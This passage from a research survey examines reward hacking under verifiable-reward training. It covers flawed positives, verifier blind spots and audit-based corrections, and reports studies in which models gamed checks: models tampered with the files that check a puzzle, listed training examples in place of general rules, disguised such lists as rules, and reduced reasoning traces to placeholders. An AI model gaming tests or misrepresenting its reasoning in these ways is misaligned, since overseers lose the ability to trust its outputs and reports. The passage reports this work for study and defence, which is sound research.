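| 14% / 27% / 59% | 18% / 72% / 10% | 66% → 80% |

In the first row, flawed positives rise from 14% to 18% of all solutions, but their share of accepted solutions falls. In the second row, sound solutions also become more common at first. They peak at about 20% when the pass rate is about 78%, then fall, dropping below their initial 14% once the pass rate exceeds about 96%.

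Whether the second row counts as reward hacking therefore depends on the definition and on when training stops. By the standard of *Correlated Proxies*, which compares the trained model with the base model, it becomes reward hacking only at the 96% point. Moya and colleagues follow Skalse and colleagues and compare any two moments in training, so for them it begins at the peak. They prove that such a pair of moments exists exactly when, at some time,

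$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The left side is the rate at which growth in the flawed share reduces the number of sound solutions, and the right side is the rate at which growth in the pass rate increases it.

The threshold of one half does not apply to models whose solutions share parameters. Moya and colleagues simulated training on eight prompts with 48 possible responses each, starting from a pass rate of two thirds. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, correctness rose along with the pass rate. At 30%, correctness rose and later fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. A small neural network showed the same pattern.

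The rejected responses also affected how correctness changed during training. With the initial share of flawed solutions fixed at 30% and hack bias starting at 1.2, the researchers varied leakage by changing only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness rose throughout when initial leakage was −3, rose and then fell when it was −1, and began to decline early when it was +1. Two models with the same mix of accepted solutions can therefore develop in opposite directions because their rejected responses differ.

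### What the training record cannot reveal

A developer might hope to notice a growing flawed share in the training logs. Moya and colleagues prove that the logs alone cannot guarantee this, under three premises:

- The record can include every prompt, solution, verdict, parameter and gradient, but no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts.
- The training procedure uses only this record.
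- Any division of the accepted solutions into correct and incorrect ones is possible.

In one world every accepted solution is sound, and in another some are flawed. If the random choices are the same, the model writes the same solutions in both worlds, receives the same verdicts and makes the same updates. The two records are identical, so any alarm based on them goes off in both worlds or in neither, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

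Knowing that some accepted solutions are flawed isn't enough to identify them. For any division of the accepted solutions into sound and flawed, the record would be the same if the sound ones were flawed and the flawed ones sound. Any method that labels a given solution from the record must therefore be wrong in one of the two cases. If the method uses randomness, its chance of error is at least one half in at least one case.

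The same swap shows that no update is guaranteed to make flawed positives rarer while sparing sound solutions, because an update that does so in one world does the reverse in the other. This includes updates with a KL penalty, which limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. For example, an average KL divergence of 0.02 from the reference model still allows the flawed-positive rate to rise or fall by up to 10 percentage points.

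The third premise is the easiest to challenge. In the swapped world of the square problem, adding four sides is a valid way to find an area and multiplying two sides is not. Anyone who knows geometry can rule that out by reading the solutions, which are in the logs. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can remove the obstacle, and that a particular monitor may succeed on a particular task. Their result means that a developer has to get this knowledge from somewhere other than the verifier, and cannot get it by recording more rewards or gradients.

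### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues propose getting the missing information from audits, each of which determines whether one accepted output is actually correct. The simplest way to use an audit is to also train the model to make the outputs found to be wrong less likely. Because the model uses the same parameters to produce different outputs, this can also make correct outputs less likely.

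Their "projected audit correction" removes the part of the push that would change the pass rate. If $p_F$ is the probability of an unwanted accepted output, the correction is

$$u = -\lambda\,P_{\perp}\nabla p_F,$$

where λ sets the strength and $P_{\perp}$ removes the component along *g*, the direction that raises the pass rate. At that moment the pass rate keeps growing at its old speed, so any probability that the correction takes from unwanted outputs goes to correct ones. Suppose the pass rate is rising by 2 points per round, of which 1.5 come from flawed positives and 0.5 from sound solutions. A correction that takes 2.5 points from flawed positives changes their growth to −1 and that of sound solutions to +3, and the total is still 2.

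The correction makes unwanted outputs rarer if it is strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the verifier's rewards. For control over a longer period, the proof needs audits that cover every unwanted output the model produces, and a correction that stays strong enough throughout. The share then obeys

$$q(t) \le q_\infty + \big(q(0) - q_\infty\big)\,e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad q_\infty = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa},$$

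where *D* is an upper limit on the pressure towards unwanted outputs and κ is a lower limit on the correction's effectiveness. The initial share fades away, but constant pressure can leave a remainder of up to $q_\infty$.

Auditing every output takes a lot of work, so a developer can audit a random sample and give each result more weight. If the developer audits one in four accepted outputs, each error found counts four times. The estimated correction is then right on average, but with a small sample, any single update can go in the wrong direction.

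To test the method on a language model, the researchers gave Qwen2-0.5B a task with a weak verifier. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt contained a hint, which was a wrong answer whose last pair was correct, so copying it always passed. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and wrong answers, then trained it for 20 rounds with GRPO. The table gives results on test prompts, averaged over five runs for each trained model.

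| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With unprojected correction | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With unprojected correction | one in four | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| With projected correction | one in four | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Ordinary GRPO almost eliminated correct answers while the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%. Either correction reversed this. The correction with projection needed only about 72 audits per run when it sampled one output in four, compared with 293 when it audited every output. Projection did not improve the final result, but it helped earlier in training. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it.

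A modest number of reliable labels redirected training in this experiment, but the conditions were favourable because a program could label every output exactly and one easily recognized habit produced the errors. The task defined correctness by the final answer, so it did not test flawed positives. Auditing reasoning would require people or a judge model to assess each solution, and their mistakes would affect the correction.

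### Measurements with a judge model

Studies of ordinary training on mathematics use judge models to identify flawed solutions. Ding and colleagues found flawed shares of 20% to 40% in three models before any further training. They then trained one of the three, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with an outcome reward. Its accuracy on the training problems rose steadily, but the flawed share stayed at around 30%.

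This is what ideal filtering would produce, and it means that flawed positives became more common as accuracy rose.

The overall share of correct solutions that are flawed can stay constant even when the share falls on some problems. Suppose that all the correct solutions initially come from easier problems and 30% of them are flawed. Later, the flawed share on those problems falls to 20%, but a third of the correct solutions now come from harder problems, where half are flawed. The overall share is still 30%. Separating the improvement from the change in the mix of problems would require following the same problems throughout training.

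Ding and colleagues argue that flawed positives help early in training and hinder later. Part of their evidence is that flawed positives were most common on problems the model rarely solved and much less common on problems it usually solved. They use a model's accuracy on a problem to estimate how far it has learned that problem. But this compares hard problems with easy ones, so it gives little evidence of how solutions to one problem change over time. In the actual training run, the share of flawed positives did not fall.

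A second experiment is more direct. The researchers repeated the training but treated every solution that the judge flagged as a failure. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved more slowly at first than with the ordinary outcome reward, but ended higher. The slow start has a plausible explanation in GRPO itself. If the only accepted solution in a group of eight is a flawed positive, penalizing it like the other seven leaves all the rewards equal, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With the outcome reward, the model at least learns to produce that answer more often. This supports the claim for one 7-billion-parameter model and one benchmark. (Their full method uses a smaller trained judge and a milder penalty.)

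### A larger run and a disagreement

Wen and colleagues found that the share of flawed solutions fell in their 32-billion-parameter run. They divided the training questions into easy ones, which the base model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts, and hard ones. For each question, they measured the fraction of correct answers that had sound reasoning. The average fraction rose steadily in both groups from the first training steps.

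Accuracy improved faster than reasoning did in both groups, so the flawed share of correct solutions can fall even as flawed positives become more common. For example, if the base model solves a question in 40% of attempts and half of those solutions are flawed, 20% of its attempts are flawed positives. If the trained model always gets the answer and 30% of its solutions are flawed, the rate is 30%.

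The two runs used the same collection of maths problems, so the problems probably don't explain the different trends. Model size or the averaging method might explain them. Wen and colleagues give every question equal weight, however many correct solutions it has, whereas a pooled share gives more weight to questions the model often solves. The judges also differed, which can affect both the level and the trend.

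Comparing the share of flawed solutions across studies is a poor way to tell whether training raised it, because the share is especially sensitive to how it is measured. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare solutions with reference solutions on MATH-500, and found that it was extremely rare for only one of the answer and the reasoning to be correct. When Mang and colleagues had the same judge look for errors and imprecise points on that benchmark, it flagged 30% of the solutions with correct answers. The solutions came from different models, but the judge's instructions and the reference solutions probably account for some of the gap.

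Keeping the same judge throughout a run avoids that problem but can make a change look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge catches 90% of flawed positives and wrongly flags 15% of sound solutions. If the true flawed share halves from 30% to 15%, the measured share falls only from 37.5% to about 26%. When the measured share stays near 30%, as in the 7-billion-parameter run, a large fall is unlikely, but a small one could go undetected. The judge's error rates may also change during training as the model's style changes.

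The average flawed share does not rise in either run, but two other studies suggest why it might not fall quickly. Samineni (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, used a measure based on formal logic to look for errors in individual steps. Reinforcement learning generally reduced these errors, most of all on problems that only the trained model solved. But traces with fewer local errors were not necessarily valid as a whole, so a judge that checks steps one by one could overstate the improvement.

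*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* examined OLMo-2-1B at 13 points during training. The researchers planted reasoning mistakes in problems and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect them. The probes' scores stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the model's internal signs of a mistake became no clearer. Another probe, trained to tell early from late versions of the model, scored 0.93 at the final answer but little better than chance on the reasoning steps. These results are consistent with training changing answers more than reasoning, but they are indirect evidence from a small model and don't measure the share of flawed solutions.

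### Problems on which reasoning does not improve

An average over all problems can also hide a group that training barely affects. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. The success rate rose during GRPO training on some of these problems, but on others it was still below 10% at the end, even though the model had found the right answer at least once and received a reward for it. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 26% of the difficult problems were in the first group and 30% were in the second.

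GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning in solutions with correct answers on a scale of 0 to 5. At the start of training, scores were lower on the unlearnable problems than on the learnable ones. The gap widened because reasoning on the learnable problems improved substantially early in training, while reasoning on many of the unlearnable ones remained poor.

One of these problems is to find the volume of the region where |*x* + *y* + *z*| + |*x* + *y* − *z*| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The model describes the region as a flat square, two of whose corners have negative coordinates. It calculates an area of 256, takes an eighth of it for no valid reason and gets 32, which is the correct volume.

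Chen and colleagues provided more reward by ensuring that every group of eight solutions included exactly one correct answer, reusing old ones where necessary, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from another source did not close it either.

They explain this by comparing the parameter updates that correct solutions to different problems would produce. Updates from easy problems pointed in similar directions, but those from unlearnable problems had little in common with any others, so what the model learned elsewhere did not carry over to them. Training on similar problems written by GPT-5 helped only slightly, even though the model learned many of the new problems. The argument that failures on other problems will discourage a faulty method depends on this carry-over, so it is weak for unlearnable problems.

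These problems yield few correct answers, so they have little effect on the overall share of flawed solutions. They matter more to a developer who samples many solutions to each difficult problem and keeps those that pass, because these few are likely to be flawed. Further training on text before the reinforcement learning stage may help. Chen and colleagues found that, in related 3-billion-parameter models, it brought the updates from difficult problems closer to those from other problems. They did not test whether it made the reasoning on difficult problems sounder.

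## Wrong outputs that the verifier accepts every time

A model can reach the correct numerical answer to a maths problem through unsound reasoning. This is harder when the output itself has to express the reasoning, as a general rule or a program does, because a faulty method usually produces a faulty output. A weak verifier may still pass that output, which makes it an accepted error rather than a flawed positive. Researchers can count accepted errors by running a stricter automatic check on the same outputs, without a judge to read the reasoning.

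### Errors that average out

A verifier can accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two error rates in one number:

$$J = \Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{correct}) - \Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

A perfect verifier has *J* = 1, and one that accepts or rejects by coin toss has *J* = 0. Under GRPO, a correct output's expected advantage exceeds a wrong output's by *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. (Wen and colleagues' theorem uses the same calculation, with sound and unsound traces in place of correct and wrong outputs.) Rad and colleagues' model therefore predicts that wrong outputs disappear if *J* is positive and replace correct ones if it is negative. Random errors slow the improvement but do not change the final result.

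They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping some of the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
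| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change was in the predicted direction. The runs were too short to show whether a model with a noisy verifier would eventually catch up.

With *J* at 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. The division by σ may explain why. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, a verifier that rejects 70% of correct programs accepts about 4% of all outputs, so σ is about 0.19 and the gap in expected advantage is 1.56. A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong programs accepts about 74% of all outputs, which raises σ to about 0.44 and reduces the gap to 0.68.

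Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped the test results for a whole group of programs at once, with a fresh random choice each time a problem came up. Flipping a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

With *p* = 0.2, the training signal on average keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Its test score, averaged over a few runs, stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean baseline of 89.0% at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. At 40% it dropped substantially. The 95% interval at 20% noise includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

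The same amount of noise did more damage when applied to individual programs than to whole groups. At a 10% rate, Qwen3 8B's best score was 89.1% with group flips and 86.4% with individual flips, though the second figure comes from only two runs. Plesner and colleagues state that their random flips do not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

### Errors that persist

If none of the tests for a sorting program contains a repeated number, a program that wrongly drops repeated numbers passes every time the model writes it. It earns the same reward as a correct program, so further training never corrects the mistake. This can happen even when the verifier's overall *J* is high. A verifier that accepts every correct program and only 1% of wrong ones has *J* = 0.99, but if that 1% is always the same program, that program still earns as much reward as a correct one.

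Persistent errors also occur in answer matching. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit in which a maths verifier accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that methods that correct for verifier error take error rates as input, but analysing non-random errors also requires knowing their pattern.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random verifier errors with "systematic" ones, which depend on the content of the problem or the output. They trained two small models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate random errors mostly delayed this rise.

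Systematically rejecting correct answers also delayed improvement in most cases. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the true one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, which brought *J* almost to zero and stalled learning.

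In another experiment, the verifier accepted any output that contained a chosen keyword. According to *Checking the Checkers*, final accuracy was 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the keyword was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". Models trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start of otherwise normal working. Those trained with "python" wrote code for the sum, which they couldn't run, and made up its output. For the sum above, one such solution gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

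To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern *t*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the pattern, and $A^*$ is the advantage each output would get from a correct verifier. A positive conditional advantage means that outputs with the pattern are right more often than average. They repeated the experiment with many three-token patterns. Rewarding a pattern that was common from the start led to collapse if its conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, while rare ones with a positive conditional advantage could spread and cause a plateau.

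The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer accepted fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to a worse final result. Using a correct verifier for one step in ten was enough to make a plateau temporary, but preventing collapse required using it for one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept producing the rewarded pattern alongside correct working.

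Egashira and colleagues inserted these errors deliberately. Two other experiments trained models with verifiers whose weaknesses were not planted, and they reached different results.

### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a logical rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. In a minimal example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can instead write "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which can't be used to classify any other train. The usual verifier accepts both the rule and the list, because it applies the output to the given trains and compares the results with their actual directions.

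Their test for this shortcut, isomorphic perturbation testing, works by renaming:

1. Check the model's output on the original task.
2. Copy the task and give every train and car a new name, leaving colours and other properties unchanged.
3. Check the same output on the copy.

The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because the copy contains no train 0. An output that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The test resembles Pasupat and Liang's altered tables, but nobody has to label the copies because each train keeps its direction. The test catches only outputs that depend on names, so a rule based on a coincidental feature, such as the length of a car, would pass both checks.

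Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The middle column below is the average of their results for the four levels.

| Model | Solved with a general rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 41% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 55% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 68% | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 80% | 84 |
| GPT-5-nano | 47% | 368 |
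| GPT-5 | 82% | 4 |

(The paper's counts by difficulty for GPT-5-mini at high effort add up to 83.)

With more reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini found more genuine rules but also used more shortcuts. Shortcuts grew faster, from none of the accepted outputs at low effort to about 5% at medium and 10% at high. Most shortcuts occurred on hard tasks. At the hardest level, GPT-5-nano found a general rule for only 3% of tasks and used a shortcut on 74%.

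Some shortcuts were plain lists of eastbound trains. Others looked like rules. GPT-5, for example, wrote that a train goes east if it has any one of a list of named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal such shortcuts. The model could also have written its list as a rule simply because the task asks for one.

They attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because no model they class as trained without it produced any. For OpenAI's models, they presume how the training was done. RLVR alone was not enough to produce shortcuts, since two OLMo-3 models trained with it produced none. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR than its predecessor, produced 13.

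A training experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and the other with a verifier that renamed the objects. Everything else was the same. They scored both models out of 10 with each verifier.

In the run with the usual verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The score from the usual verifier then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. A verifier that accepts lists can therefore lead a model to produce them, at least in this setting.

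In the run with the weaker verifier, the true reward stopped rising but did not fall below its starting level. This is a plateau in Egashira and colleagues' terms, and *Correlated Proxies* would not count it as reward hacking. All the results also come from one kind of task, so they do not show how often such shortcuts appear elsewhere.

### Programs that pass weak tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied weak tests that developers already use. MBPP comes with about three tests per problem. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred more, which reject some programs that pass the originals. Zhang trained models with GRPO on 250 of the problems, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and only the extra tests in the other. Both sets used the same models, tasks and training settings.

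The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with five runs of 400 steps under each reward. Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the measure and the criterion for success before seeing the results. Weak tests would count as doing no important harm if they lowered the score from the extra tests by less than 1.5 percentage points on problems outside the training set.

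For the main model, training with the weak tests instead of the extra tests lowered performance on new problems by 0.20 points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 on the loss. Both sets of runs improved on the original model, so failed training does not explain the small difference. The training rewards were less reliable, because models trained with the weak tests received 8.37 points more reward than those trained with the extra tests, without a matching gain on new problems.

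A program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones may still be correct, because the extra tests also contain mistakes. Zhang therefore audited all 2,821 such programs that had earned a reward in the main model's training. About 48% were wrong, with an interval of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. The estimate fell from 69% as Zhang refined the audit rules. The figures for the other two models were 45% and 63%.

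Zhang could predict where the accepted errors would occur by sampling 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and running both sets of tests. The share of passing programs that failed the extra tests correlated at 0.80 with the same share during training. Eighteen of the 250 problems produced about half of the suspect rewards, so a developer could repair the tests for those problems first. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching verifiers for such weaknesses before training.

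The average result does not rule out harm on some kinds of problems. On new problems whose original tests were weak, the main model scored 1.6 points lower after training with the original tests than after training with the extra ones. DeepSeek-Coder showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction, so this may be due to chance. The experiment also could not reliably detect an overall loss smaller than about 1.5 points.

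### Selecting existing errors and learning new ones

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. In the main model's runs, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was about 15% both early in training and at the end. On the problem that produced the most truly wrong programs, all 55 were different, so the model had not settled on a single trick.

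Samples from the untrained models are more direct evidence. Zhang chose 11 cases in which a trained model persistently gave a characteristic wrong output, sampled programs from the untrained models, and kept those that passed only the original tests. In 9 of the 11 cases, the characteristic output was at least as common among these programs as it was after training.

Even so, the reward sometimes directly favoured wrong programs. In about 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to suspect programs.

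Rewarding the listing of trains had a larger effect, probably because listing is a single easy method that works on every task. When the model earns a reward for a list on one task, the update can make lists more likely on all the others. A program that mishandles one MBPP problem doesn't give the model a method it can use on other problems, so rewarding it has little effect on them. This difference is relevant to Moya and colleagues' condition for a growing share of accepted errors, which depends on how the updates from different outputs combine.

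The amount of training may also matter. In Helff and colleagues' run, the gap opened only halfway through, and the OLMo model with more RLVR was the one that used shortcuts. Zhang's main runs lasted 400 steps, past the point where that gap opened, so step count alone does not explain the difference. But Helff and colleagues used a much larger model and 64 data-centre processors for about two days, so each of their steps probably involved far more training.

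Zhang also trained the two smaller models to 800 steps in a preregistered continuation and found no growth in accepted errors. The evidence for this is good in DeepSeek-Coder, but the test would probably not have detected a rise of four percentage points in Llama. These results don't rule out growth in larger models or on longer tasks.

Training can blur the line between selecting an error the model already makes and teaching it a new one. In Rad and colleagues' model, training can never create an output whose initial probability is zero, because the model must produce an output before it can be rewarded for it. By that argument, listing also began as a rare behaviour that training selected. But their model treats each problem separately. In a real network, rewards for listing on some tasks can make a list likely on a task where the model would almost never have written one. Listing is then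 new for that task, even if the model already did it on others. Helff and colleagues' two scores stayed close early in training, so lists were probably rare at the start. Drawing many samples from the model before training, as Zhang did, would show how rare they were.

An error can also become common before reinforcement learning starts. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the files that define and check it. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the check, as in rejection fine-tuning. About 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept had passed by tampering.

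Two of eight models learned to tamper when trained by reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on the filtered solutions before reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, all six still almost never tampered. During reinforcement learning, the tampering rate rose to between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and both models got worse at solving the puzzles. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly tampered at all. A few bad examples in fine-tuning can therefore have a large effect during reinforcement learning, but the effect depends strongly on the model.

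Misra and colleagues found almost the opposite, that reinforcement learning repaired nearly all the accuracy lost to corrupted fine-tuning data. The verifiers probably account for much of the difference. Misra and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers, so the model earned nothing when a corrupted habit led to a wrong answer, whereas the verifier in *Countdown-Code* always accepted tampering.

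Khalifa and colleagues also tried removing every tampered solution before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. Tampering then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any remedy they tried. The filter had to run only once, on a fixed set of solutions, but it required an exact check of whether each solution really solved its puzzle.

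## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Unlike a faulty program, a flawed positive has an error only in its reasoning trace. How to interpret that error depends on whether the model used the trace to reach its answer, because a model can write a trace without relying on it.

### Sound, used and sufficient

A trace is sound if its steps are valid and together justify the answer. It is used if the model's answer depends on it. It is sufficient if a reader who sees only the trace, without the question, could recover the answer. These invented traces for the square with 4 cm sides each have one property without the other two:

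| Trace | Sound | Used | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The area is the side times itself, so multiply the given side by itself." The model would answer 16 without writing this. | Yes | No | No |
| "Lamp, lamp, river." The words are a private code for a partial result that the model needs. | No | Yes | No |
| "The area is 4 + 4 + 4 + 4." The model had already recalled 16. | No | No | Yes |

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) defines a trace as faithful if it reflects how the model really reached its decision. The model's use of the trace is only part of faithfulness. In the private code example, the answer depends on the trace, but the words don't describe any calculation. A faithful trace can also be unsound. If a model adds up the four sides and writes that it does, it gives a faithful account of a bad method.

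### Two measurements

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure use and sufficiency separately. For use, they cut the trace after each token and make the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's eventual answer when it has only the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability when it has all $T$. The causal importance of the reasoning is

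$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

Bernoulli(*p*) is a yes-or-no distribution with probability *p* of yes. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. For a trace of four tokens, the calculation might go like this:

| Tokens kept | Probability of the answer | Divergence from the full trace |
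|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 |

The average is about 0.25. If the probability were 0.9 at every cut, the score would be zero. The score also depends on where in the trace the model finds the answer. A model that finds it in the first tenth and spends the rest checking will get a low score, even if it needed that first tenth to answer.

For sufficiency, they delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace and give the remaining text *t′* to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which has to follow the steps without using outside knowledge. It does this once with the question *q* and once without it:

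$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q, t')\big].$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the second model's answer, and a trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The sufficiency score is the average over many traces. "Multiply the given side by itself" would score 0, because nobody can get 16 from it without the question. "4 + 4 + 4 + 4" would score 1, so a high score is no evidence of soundness. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a trace can also score well with necessary steps missing.

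### What happened during training

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and an outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the other tasks.

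Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved. On a matrix transformation task, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate matrices. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B's whole trace on the number puzzle futoshiki was "reasoning process here" by the end of training, which is the placeholder text from its instructions.

Such a trace can hardly contribute much to the answer, and a further experiment with models trained to answer directly supports this. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models finished about 5 points more accurate on average than the ones that wrote reasoning. On the remaining tasks, the models that wrote reasoning had an 18-point advantage. The outcome reward did little to preserve a useful trace on tasks that the model could learn without one.

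The result was different on the most difficult level of the MATH benchmark, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues describe the longer traces as clearer and more detailed, but the example they give is a flawed positive. The problem asks for the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region, and calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. A reader could easily recover the answer from this trace even though its reasoning is wrong.

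*RFEval* (2026) also suggests that outcome rewards can weaken the link between the reasoning trace and the answer. It compared publicly released versions of the same base models and found that reinforcement learning can reduce faithfulness while answers remain accurate.

### Two remedies

One remedy is a little supervised training before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with scores close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning only, leaving out the final answers, and then trained it with the outcome reward as before. These are approximate results at the end of training:

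| Worked solutions used | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the worked solutions and generally finished between 50% and 63% with larger sets of them.

It isn't clear how much of this came from the content of o3-mini's solutions and how much from their layout. When Misra and colleagues used eight wrong sums before GRPO, accuracy on GSM8K reached 69.3%, compared with 60.9% for eight correct sums and 35.0% for GRPO alone. A few examples can evidently help a model a good deal without teaching it any valid reasoning. Fine-tuning on solutions with o3-mini's layout but invalid steps would help separate the two effects.

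The other remedy adds one of the two scores to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

To save computation, the researchers cut the trace at only ten points when they used causal importance as a reward. Rewarding either property, with α or β set to 1, generally improved both and left final accuracy about the same as with the outcome reward alone. On tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers, the extra reward did not reliably raise accuracy.

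Rewarding sufficiency gives the model an obvious shortcut of copying the question into the trace. Yu and colleagues therefore also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and sufficiency still improved. Another weakness is that, with α = 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace earns 0 + 1 = 1, the same as a correct answer with an insufficient trace. Neither the correctness score nor the sufficiency score measures whether the steps are valid, so the triangle solution would probably earn the full reward. *CRoS* (2026) proposes a related reward that scrambles the reasoning steps while preserving the content of each one.

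### Training on the wrong traces

If models needed valid traces to reach correct answers, training them on irrelevant traces should ruin their accuracy. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with small models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the steps a standard search algorithm (A*) took to solve it, and the correct path. In a second version of the data, they swapped the traces between mazes, so that each trace had the right format but described a different maze.

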